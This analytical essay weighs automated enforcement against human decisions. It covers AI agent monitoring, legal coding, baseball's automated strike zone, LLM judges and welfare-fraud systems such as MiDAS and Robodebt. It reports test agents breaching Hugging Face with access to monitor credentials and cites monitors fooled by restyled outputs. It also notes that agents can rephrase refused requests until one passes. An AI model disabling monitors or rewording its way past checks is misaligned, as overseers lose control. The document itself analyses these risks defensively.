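The change matters most when people are unsure. On June 27, the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they must pause a test after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is wrong. A person still decides, but must choose the pause if time runs out.

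OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short period. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That would help if an incident unfolded faster or if everybody was asleep.

OpenAI estimates, though, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plenty of time for a person to stop a test, which suggests that fully automatic enforcement wasn't necessary for this incident. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

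### Nvidia's promise of milliseconds

On September 28, 2026, Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform. One part, OpenShell, is open-source software that runs an agent in a restricted environment, records its actions and checks its outgoing requests against a policy. The other part, Sentry, is an optional watchdog that runs on a separate chip. Nvidia says that if an agent moves outside its permitted boundaries, Sentry can quarantine or stop it within milliseconds (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*).

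Nvidia (2026) compares this with web browsers, which became safer when they isolated each page instead of trusting its code. The Hugging Face incident is another reason to put the watchdog on separate hardware. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. If agents could use such access to switch off a monitor, its alerts would not reach a person. An agent should have more difficulty reaching a chip outside its software environment.

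Automatic enforcement can act within milliseconds, and it can detect a breach that quickly if the policy already describes it. That speed doesn't help if the agent does something harmful that the policy allows. When a case is ambiguous, someone still has to work out what the agent was doing, as OpenAI's responders tried to do on June 27.

A company can quarantine an agent quickly and still involve people in the decision. Mascellino describes how Salesforce connected OpenShell to the messaging service Slack, so users can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions. A company could also hold the agent in quarantine until an engineer decides whether to release it.

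Nvidia executive Justin Boitano told reporters that the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if AI developers had used it in early tests, according to TechSpot. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the chips that Sentry runs on and had agreed to buy Hugging Face. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, points out that using AI to monitor AI will also increase demand for chips.

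These launch reports attribute the millisecond figure to Nvidia and cite no independent test of it. Besides measuring the speed of the quarantine, outside researchers would need to count how many escapes the platform misses and how often it quarantines an agent that has done nothing wrong.

### When a fast machine does the damage

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which began running old, disused code. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent out millions of orders and made about four million trades.

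The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, published its findings in 2013. People at Knight were slow at several points in the response. Before the market opened, a system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading started, staff couldn't find the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

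Fast automatic trading caused Knight's losses, but an automatic stop could have limited them. Nobody could have approved four million trades one at a time. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any software that would stop the trading. Such software could have halted the system very early without identifying the fault, and staff could then have looked for the fault while losing much less money. The Knight case is therefore better evidence for automatic holds than for human approval of every action.

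The Patriot shootdowns are harder to interpret. Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them with little help from its crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both men on board, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had mistaken each aircraft for a missile.

A person did decide to fire at the Tornado. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the firing crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. So a short pause might have saved the two men aboard, even if the firing crew had learned nothing new themselves.

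The crew had reason not to wait, because a real missile could have killed them. But in 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board called for more operator control.

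Patriot's operators used a procedure suited to the most urgent case when the usual danger was hitting a friendly aircraft. A company would make a similar mistake if it designed all its security around CrowdStrike's 27-second record. It might shut down computers instantly even though, in most of those cases, an engineer would have had time to check.

Stanislav Petrov had more time than the Patriot crew. On September 26, 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Within minutes he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar hadn't confirmed any. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches.

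Petrov couldn't have launched Soviet missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so he may not have prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with doing so. He later said the odds that the alarm was real had been about even. One correct guess isn't much evidence that people are good at judging alarms.

The episode shows why a delay can be worthwhile even when the threat is enormous. American missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive and would have appeared on ground radar before then. Waiting a few minutes would therefore have brought better evidence, and nobody could have recalled a retaliatory missile after launch. A machine that responded within milliseconds would have used only the satellite data, which was wrong.

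### What would settle the question for a particular use

An organisation needs to know how quickly its own incidents become irreversible and how quickly its staff respond. It can learn both from past incidents and staged attacks, as long as some of the staged attacks happen outside working hours, such as early on a Sunday morning. The most useful result is the share of incidents in which harm occurs before a person can decide, which record and average times don't show.

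Suppose a company stages 200 breaches. After detection, 10 become irreversible within a minute, another 8 within five minutes and another 22 within 20 minutes. The remaining 160 take longer. The security team takes 20 minutes to respond: 12 before someone reads the alert, 5 to decide and 3 to act. The team is therefore too late in 40 of the 200 cases.

If a pager and a stop button make noticing a problem and acting on it almost instant, the response takes five minutes and the team is too late in only 18 cases, or 9%. The company has then prevented more than half of the late responses without automating any decisions. In the remaining 18 cases, a human decision is too slow.

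How the company should handle those 18 depends on who caused them. It can require its own agents to ask permission first, but an automatic hold may be the only way to prevent harm from an outside attacker. Even then, the decision rule for holds applies, because shutting down a hospital's equipment could do more harm than the attack.

The company would also have to repeat the exercise as intruders get faster. CrowdStrike's average breakout time was 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. A team that needed 35 minutes would have been faster than the average intruder in 2024 but slower in 2025.

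## Whether rules can be turned into code without changing them

A machine can enforce only the coded form of a rule, so someone has to turn the written rule into code. Supporters of automatic enforcement often treat this as clerical work. They expect the machine to apply the rule as written and to treat similar cases the same way, which officials often fail to do.

Officials sometimes treat like cases differently. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) summarizes a study of Lyft drivers in Florida, which found that police were 33% more likely to ticket minority drivers for speeding than white drivers and fined them 34% more, although the two groups drove alike. A speed sensor doesn't detect a driver's race. But a machine treats cases alike only if its code classifies them as alike, and programmers who start from the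 same rule can disagree about which cases those are.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each received the speeds a car had recorded on a real commute of about an hour, and the speed limits on the route. Working alone, each had two weeks to write a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

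The students worked under three sets of instructions. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, along with an in-person explanation of it.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets for the same drive ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The number still varied within the group given the specification, but by less.

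A few seconds of driving can produce such a spread. Suppose the limit is 65 miles per hour and six readings, taken one second apart, are 64, 66, 67, 65, 68 and 66.

- A program that tickets every reading above the limit issues four tickets.
- A program that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence issues two.
- A program that allows one ticket per trip issues one.
- A program that ignores anything less than ten miles per hour over the limit issues none.

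The speed limit alone doesn't determine which program is right. An officer with a speed gun usually takes one measurement and writes one ticket, so legislators had little reason to say how many offences a minute of speeding counts as. The car in the experiment also went over the limit on hills, even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. Programmers have to decide whether to allow for this, and either choice is a decision about the law.

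Each of the 52 programs would presumably issue the same tickets if run again on the same data, but the programs applied rather different laws. A city that bought one of them would treat its drivers alike, but under a law that a programmer had partly written. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one woman, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

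Results from students without legal training are limited evidence that coding a rule changes it, since a city would presumably check its software more carefully before fining anyone. But checking the software carefully wouldn't settle which reading of the rule the city should choose. Shay and colleagues warned against leaving that choice to contractors, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide even details that seem small. They proposed creating a body to set standards for such systems and letting the public examine the code.

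Coding the posted speed limit exactly can also change the rule. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that legislators wrote many laws expecting lenient enforcement. New York made its margin of ten miles per hour public by writing it into the statute. Near Prague, according to Dušek and Traxler, speed cameras led to tickets only for drivers at least 14 kilometres per hour over the limit. Officials never announced that threshold, so drivers couldn't learn it from the signs or the law.

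Hartzog and colleagues want to keep some inefficiency in enforcement. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that a government that automates one of these should keep or add human judgement in another. If cameras caught every speeder, for example, people might decide which cases deserved a fine. This protects the discretion that many lawyers value, but it gives up some of the consistency that made automation attractive.

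### Lawyers on the team and official code

An obvious remedy is to have programmers work with lawyers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* by giving 15 teams an excerpt from the American bankruptcy code. Each team had to build a tool that asks members of the public about their circumstances and tells them how the law applies. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings and the teams' conversations, messages and code.

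Even among the teams with a legal expert, most built tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is. The law students and programmers approached the text differently and had no good way to combine their methods. The participants didn't notice the mistakes, so asking a team whether its code is faithful to the law is a poor test.

The study was small, and experienced lawyers with months to work might do much better. The tools also only gave advice. But being too strict matters more in a program that acts, because anyone it wrongly turns away loses the benefit immediately. Escher and colleagues mention a real example of an invented rule, in which Colorado's benefits software asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a term that appeared in none of the legal texts.

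Some computer scientists think the difficulty of translating rules into code is a reason to do more of it. In the 1980s, Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program, which forced them to confront imprecise passages that a reader might pass over. Others have since developed Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into software, and applied a similar approach to the French tax code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has promoted official machine-readable versions of rules so that companies and agencies don't each have to interpret the text themselves.

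*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) instead leaves the law as it is. It takes every reading of Italy's electoral law that could work as an algorithm, applies each one to the complete data from the 2022 general election, and measures how much the choice of reading affects the outcome. Electoral law is a useful test because it is largely arithmetic, yet its ambiguities can still lead to different outcomes.

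An official coded version would help with the speed limit too. If a legislature stated in code that an unbroken stretch of speeding counts as one offence, 52 programmers would not have to guess. This would still change the rule, since the old text didn't say it, but elected legislators would be making the change in public. They couldn't do this for every rule, because some are vague on purpose. A law against driving "recklessly" is useful partly because nobody has to list the ways of being reckless in advance.

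### Seven years of automating the strike zone

Baseball's rule for calling strikes seems more likely to translate exactly into code. The pitcher throws the ball towards a batter, and if the batter doesn't swing, an umpire decides whether any part of the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above a plate on the ground. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter, and if not, it is called a "ball", which counts against the pitcher.

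Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a box as wide and as deep as home plate, running from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers, measured when the batter is ready to swing. Cameras can now track a pitch to within a fraction of an inch. Yet Major League Baseball (MLB) spent seven years working out how to automate ball and strike calls. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes that process. The researchers interviewed seven MLB executives and 11 fans, watched games that used the system, attended umpire training camps and examined historical documents.

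MLB tested the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) mostly in lower leagues. The table simplifies the chronology that Wang and colleagues compiled from press reports.

| Year | Change to the zone | Who called the pitches |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Three-dimensional box, 17 inches wide, based on height | The machine called every pitch |
| 2020 | Width raised to 19 inches | The machine |
| 2021 | Flat plane from 28% to 56% of the batter's height | The machine |
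| 2022 | Plane from 27% to 51% of height | The machine in some games, umpires with challenges in others |
| 2023 | Top and bottom based on stance, width back to 17 inches, plane moved to the middle of the plate | Both formats |
| 2024 | Plane from 27% to 53.5% of height | Umpires, with challenges to the machine |

These changes are large enough to alter games. For a six-foot batter, lowering the top of the zone from 56% to 51% of height moves it down 3.6 inches, more than the width of a baseball.

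The strike zone in the final version of MLB's automated ball-strike system (ABS) differs from the rulebook's in almost every dimension. ABS bases the zone on the batter's standing height instead of his stance, and uses a flat plane halfway along the plate instead of a box. Both rules treat like batters alike, but by different measures of likeness, so two equally tall batters who crouch by different amounts get different zones under the rulebook and the same zone under ABS.

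Wang and colleagues explain the result through four values that MLB had to balance.

In 2023, MLB tried basing the automated strike zone on the batter's stance, but this wasn't technically feasible. Its tracking system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder, and the league worried about unreliable data. Height is easier because it can be measured once, with the batter standing up straight without cleats.

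MLB chose the percentages partly for economic reasons. Fans wanted more action, so the league looked for a zone that would reduce both strikeouts and walks, which end a batter's turn without the ball being hit into play. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks. The league settled on 27% and 53.5%, which produced slightly fewer strikeouts in testing, though the rulebook's definition gives no reason to choose 53.5% over 54%.

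Wang and colleagues call the third value integrity and stability, meaning that the game should stay close to what players already knew. A curveball can drop so sharply that it clips a corner of the box, which makes it a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually call it a ball. When the machine applied the box as written, players found the zone uncomfortable. To match the umpires' calls more closely, MLB moved towards a flat plane in the middle of the plate, which those curveballs tend to miss. An executive said that the league had asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes.

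Gamesmanship affected how much the machine would decide. Baseball catchers practise "framing", which means receiving a pitch with subtle movements that make it look like a strike. Many players and fans consider this an art, though an outsider might call it cheating. Framing does not work against a camera, but it still works if an umpire makes the first call.

MLB had a well-developed machine for calling pitches by 2024, but most players, coaches and fans didn't want it to call every pitch. In an MLB survey that year, 54% of players and coaches preferred umpires with a right to challenge calls, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% wanted the machine to call every pitch. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%.

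The league adopted the challenge format for every regular-season game in 2026. An umpire calls each pitch, and a team that disagrees can challenge the call, with ABS making the final decision. A team keeps its challenge if ABS overturns the call and loses the right to challenge after two failed challenges. In one of the highest minor leagues in 2024, teams made an average of 3.9 challenges a game, covering about 1% of pitches. Automation therefore decides only the few calls that players think are worth risking a challenge on.

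Fans trust those rulings. Some told Wang and colleagues that ABS was about 99% accurate, citing the ten-second animation that shows the ball meeting or missing the zone. League officials have reported a median tracking error of 0.17 inches. Neither the animation nor the error figure shows that the zone is in the right place, because the figure measures only how well the system locates the ball, and the animation compares the pitch with the ABS zone rather than the rulebook's.

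### What baseball can't show about law

Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. They want evaluators to ask how people experience a system as well as how closely it matches the written rule. They reason the same way about online platforms, where users learn what a moderation algorithm removes and adapt to that, regardless of the written policy.

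The idea that the software is the rule seems right as a description of what people face. A driver near Prague who wanted to avoid a ticket needed to know about the 14 kilometres, not the sign. But it would be dangerous as a standard for judging a welfare office's system, because software that is the rule can't be wrong about the rule, and a claimant whom it refuses has nothing to appeal to. Courts can overturn an agency's decision because the statute exists separately from the agency's software.

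The league also had freedoms that an agency lacks. MLB governs the sport, so it could move the top of the strike zone by several inches as long as players, umpires and fans accepted the result. An agency that moved an income limit because another figure was easier for its database to use would break the law. MLB could also experiment for years in lower leagues, where a bad version spoiled some games, whereas testing five versions of a benefits rule on real claimants would leave some of them without money.

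A wrong call in baseball helps one team about as much as it hurts the other, so false positives and false negatives do roughly equal harm, which is often not true in law. Baseball players also see every call, know the rules well and can object within seconds, while someone who has lost a benefit may not learn why for months.

The survey shows what people want from a game they enjoy partly for its human skill. Its findings may not apply to areas such as tax enforcement, where few people would value skill at fooling an inspector. Wang and colleagues also did their research before the first full season with ABS, so attitudes may have changed since, and they interviewed no current players or umpires.

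The study is most useful as evidence of how turning a rule into code can change it. The rule was physical and had a published definition, but it still changed, even with excellent cameras and seven years of work. It would be surprising if a rule about "suitable accommodation" or "genuine effort to find work" could be coded without changing.

### Language models as judges

Language models seem to avoid the problem, because they can apply a word such as "reckless" without a coded definition. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that legal terms have "open texture", meaning a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. His best-known example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle. A language model can consider whether the ban covers a child's electric scooter, even if no programmer listed scooters.

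In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) argues that better models won't remove the difficulty. Li distinguishes missing information, which AI can help supply, from conflicts over what a situation means, which people have to resolve among themselves. Li's argument is conceptual, offers no data, and understates what a model can do. A model can choose one reasonable interpretation of "vehicle" and apply it to a thousand scooters, but it can't give the people who lose under that interpretation a reason to accept its authority to choose.

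In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o decides a legal case, using a task that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The task was to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, which had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which should make no legal difference, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or didn't. The judges' decisions depended more on sympathy than on precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and Posner and Saran had little success prompting it to behave more like the judges.

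In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 with an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Some versions gave a firm rule for choosing the state, and others gave a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

These results support the claim that a model can apply the law as written more faithfully than a judge. But "correct" here means the answer the researchers thought the law required. Where the law was a looser standard, some of the judges' departures may have been the kind of judgement a standard is meant to allow. Both experiments also used one carefully prepared dispute, with the facts settled and the relevant law supplied, while a monitor in a company or a benefits office has to handle incomplete files and badly written messages.

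*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (Jonathan Choi, 2025) reports less favourable results. Choi asked models to interpret legal language and found that their judgements changed with the phrasing of the prompt, the method of turning the model's output into an answer and the choice of model. The judgements also failed to match ordinary people's understanding of the words, which Choi measured with a survey. Kolt, who cites Choi alongside Posner and Saran, calls judicial decision-making perhaps the most controversial of the legal tasks that models now perform.

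Choi's findings are compatible with Posner and Saran's. Posner and Saran changed the facts and the law to see whether the model responded to the right ones, while Choi changed the question's wording but not its meaning. A model can pass Posner and Saran's test perfectly and still give a different answer when a clerk rephrases the question.

AI monitors have a similar weakness. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Francisco Eiras, Eliott Zemour and colleagues examined models that classify another model's output as safe or harmful. Changing only the style of the output raised a monitor's miss rate on harmful content by up to 24 percentage points. When the researchers altered outputs to fool the monitors, some monitors classified every harmful output as safe.

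GPT-4o and the monitors in that study are old, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. GPT-5's perfect score suggests this is true for clear legal questions. But a high score on one wording doesn't show how much a model's answers change when the wording does, so a company has to test that on the monitor it uses.

### Consistent and wrong

Defenders of automation often present evidence that a system is consistent as though it showed that the system is correct. A system is consistent if it gives the same answer to cases that are alike in every way that matters under the rule, and correct if it gives the answer the rule requires.

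Suppose an agency handles 1,000 claims, 100 of them from people with irregular incomes. Its software decides the other 900 correctly but gets all 100 of these wrong, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it averaged people's income over periods in which their earnings had varied. Officials with the same 90% accuracy would also make 100 mistakes, but these would be scattered at random across all the claims.

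The agency's software looks far better than officials do on a test of consistency. If the agency ran every file through the software twice, the two sets of answers would agree completely. Two officials deciding the same files independently would agree on only 82% of them, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%.

An appeal gives the opposite result, because a second official reviewing the officials' 100 mistakes would correct about 90, while running the software again on its own 100 would correct none. The software's errors also all fall on one group of people, who may be poorer than the rest. A programmer who found the fault could, however, correct all 100 errors at once, whereas no single change could repair the officials' scattered mistakes. Running the software repeatedly will never reveal the fault, because it will give the same results each time.

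Even a deterministic monitor, such as Kaptein and colleagues' policy engine, may give different scores to two descriptions of the same action, and either score may be wrong.

A company could measure an automated monitor's consistency and correctness separately. It might write 50 test cases under its policy and have the people responsible for the policy agree on the right answers. It could then reword each case 20 times without changing the facts. Comparing the monitor's answers across the 20 versions would measure consistency, and comparing them with the agreed answers would measure correctness. Where the people responsible can't agree on an answer, the policy is unclear, and they should decide what it requires before automating its enforcement.

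The rewordings matter most when the monitor checks requests from an AI agent, because an agent can try again. Suppose a monitor wrongly allows 5% of the wordings of a forbidden request. An agent that tries 20 independent wordings has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone, since rephrasing a refused request is an ordinary way to get a task done. A monitor that checks each request separately will miss this pattern, so the company should also count refusals and pause an agent that keeps asking for the same thing in different words.

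## What errors cost when nobody checks first

A monitor can classify 99% of accounts correctly and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them break a rule. Its monitor flags 99% of the violators (990 accounts) and 1% of everyone else (9,990 accounts), so only about 9% of the flagged accounts broke the rule. If the platform banned every flagged account, it would ban about ten innocent accounts for each violator.

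This happens because innocent people so greatly outnumber violators. Let b be the share of accounts that break the rule (the base rate), s the share of violators the monitor catches, and f the share of innocent accounts it wrongly flags. Then

precision = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The table keeps s at 99% and changes the other two.

| Violators per million accounts | Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
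|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 91% |

If the monitor in the top row caught all 1,000 violators, its precision would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Either figure is too low even for the temporary bank freeze in the earlier example, which required at least a 17% chance of theft. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the monitor as 99% accurate, because it classifies 99% of accounts correctly.

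Precision also falls as enforcement removes violators. Suppose the platform in the second row bans everyone its monitor flags. Only 100 violators remain, so the next time the same monitor runs, it flags 99 of them and about 9,800 innocent people. Its precision has dropped from 50% to 1%.

A second check can correct most of these errors. If the platform in the top row put its 10,980 flagged accounts through another test with the same error rates, that test would flag 980 violators and only 100 innocent people, a precision of 91%. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first.

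### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. A federal judge described the process in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*:

1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed.
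2. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If the person didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS found that they had committed fraud. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person said they hadn't given false information on purpose.
4. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
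5. If the person didn't pay, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

Fraud requires intent to deceive, but MiDAS was not programmed to determine intent. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, an examiner opened a fraud case, and a questionnaire appeared in her online account. She said she never saw it. In May 2015 the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

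The discrepancies were often false too. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February and March. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, those wages come to about $460 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming. In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. Of the findings it reversed, 72% were based on this kind of averaging, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

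MiDAS also lacked information that people had given the agency. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a landscaping worker who had truthfully reported quitting his job. The agency denied him benefits for that reason, and then MiDAS accused him of fraud. Other people faxed documents that went to an archive MiDAS couldn't read.

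Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The fraud cases from this period involved 49,910 people. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

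In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had therefore often identified a real overpayment, but the finding of fraud could multiply the debt by five. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages when the employer didn't supply weekly figures, as many didn't. Some of the people in those cases may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove.

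Staff were involved in more than a third of the reviewed cases, but they could reach a finding by following the same decision trees as the computer. The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much staff helped, because the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the start. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS only recommend decisions, with an examiner reviewing them, and to make its staff less reluctant to find fraud.

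Judges hearing appeals began blaming MiDAS for false findings in April 2014, but the agency kept using it to decide cases without human review for more than a year afterward. The state had little financial reason to stop sooner. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, after claimants had sued and local reporters had begun investigating. Michigan later banned fraud findings that rely only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

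Appealing on time didn't necessarily protect people either. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman promptly protested a bill for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund six months later, while his protest was still unresolved. Three months after that, it accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money.

A federal appeals court was more favourable to the agency in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023). It found that the four people still suing had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money. It ruled that the law hadn't been clear enough to hold two supervisors liable, but didn't decide whether the notices were adequate. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state agreed to pay $20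 million to about 3,000 people in a separate case.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients whom the government had overpaid. According to Information Age, its software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings. If the estimate didn't match what the person had reported, the system could raise a debt.

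Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the system estimates that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and calculates that she was overpaid.

The average would be about right for someone with steady wages, but many people claim benefits because their work isn't steady. The Conversation points out that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

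The government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in these debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any of the debts that relied on averaging. In that sense the error rate was 100%, but nobody knows how many of those people had received too much. Finding out would require each person's actual earnings for each fortnight, and the government had raised the debts without that information.

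Officials did much of the work on Robodebt by hand at first, and staff still took calls and handled disputes after the automated version began in 2016. But according to the Law Society Journal, the burden of proof had moved to recipients, who now had to show that they didn't owe the money. That could mean finding payslips from years earlier, and someone who had lost them might receive a debt even if an official dealt with the case.

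The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry. The government kept it going for almost three more years, despite individual complaints from thousands of people. It stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, when a legal challenge by Deanna Amato, a recipient, was about to succeed.

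SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some recipients went without food and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Much of that is probably money the government was never entitled to, since the total is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements.

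The inquiry also heard that fraud in the welfare system was "miniscule", according to its preface in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). With so little fraud, most of the people a fraud monitor accused would be honest unless its false-positive rate was extremely low. Overpayments are more common than fraud because honest people can receive them by mistake. A more careful version of Robodebt might therefore have found many real overpayments.

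The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff generally not start or continue collecting a debt while someone is disputing it. Under that rule, Bauserman could have kept his tax refund until the Michigan agency had read his protest.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. Many faced bills of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

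The benefit covered part of the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. Officials and courts read the law as all or nothing, so if a family received €10,000 but couldn't show that it had paid the last €200 of its own share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Many of these parents had made a small mistake, so the scandal has no single error rate. A monitor that flagged them would have correctly identified a mistake, but the demand would still have been far out of proportion to it.

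From 2013, a machine-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk, and that officials weren't told why an application had scored highly. They had to look for a problem without knowing what it might be, which probably made it harder to conclude that there wasn't one.

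Officials stopped the payments and demanded the money, so this wasn't automatic enforcement. The case is better evidence against harsh rules and biased selection than against enforcement without human review, though highly automated enforcement of the same rule could have ruined the same families faster.

Journalists, a few members of parliament and the parents' lawyers uncovered the scandal over several years. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court gave up the all-or-nothing reading of the law it had long upheld. A parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

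### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube's Content ID compares videos with music and film that rights holders have supplied. When it finds a match, it makes a copyright claim and applies the action the rights holder has chosen, such as blocking the video or taking its advertising revenue. Rights holders made 2.2 billion Content ID claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. They chose to earn money from the video in over 90% of these claims, so a false positive usually costs the uploader some income but leaves the video online.

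Uploaders disputed only 0.54% of the automated claims and won over 65% of all disputes. If nearly all the claims were automated, uploaders filed about 12 million disputes and won about 7.7 million. Those wins are about 0.35% of all claims, which would be an excellent error rate if every uploader with a good case disputed the claim.

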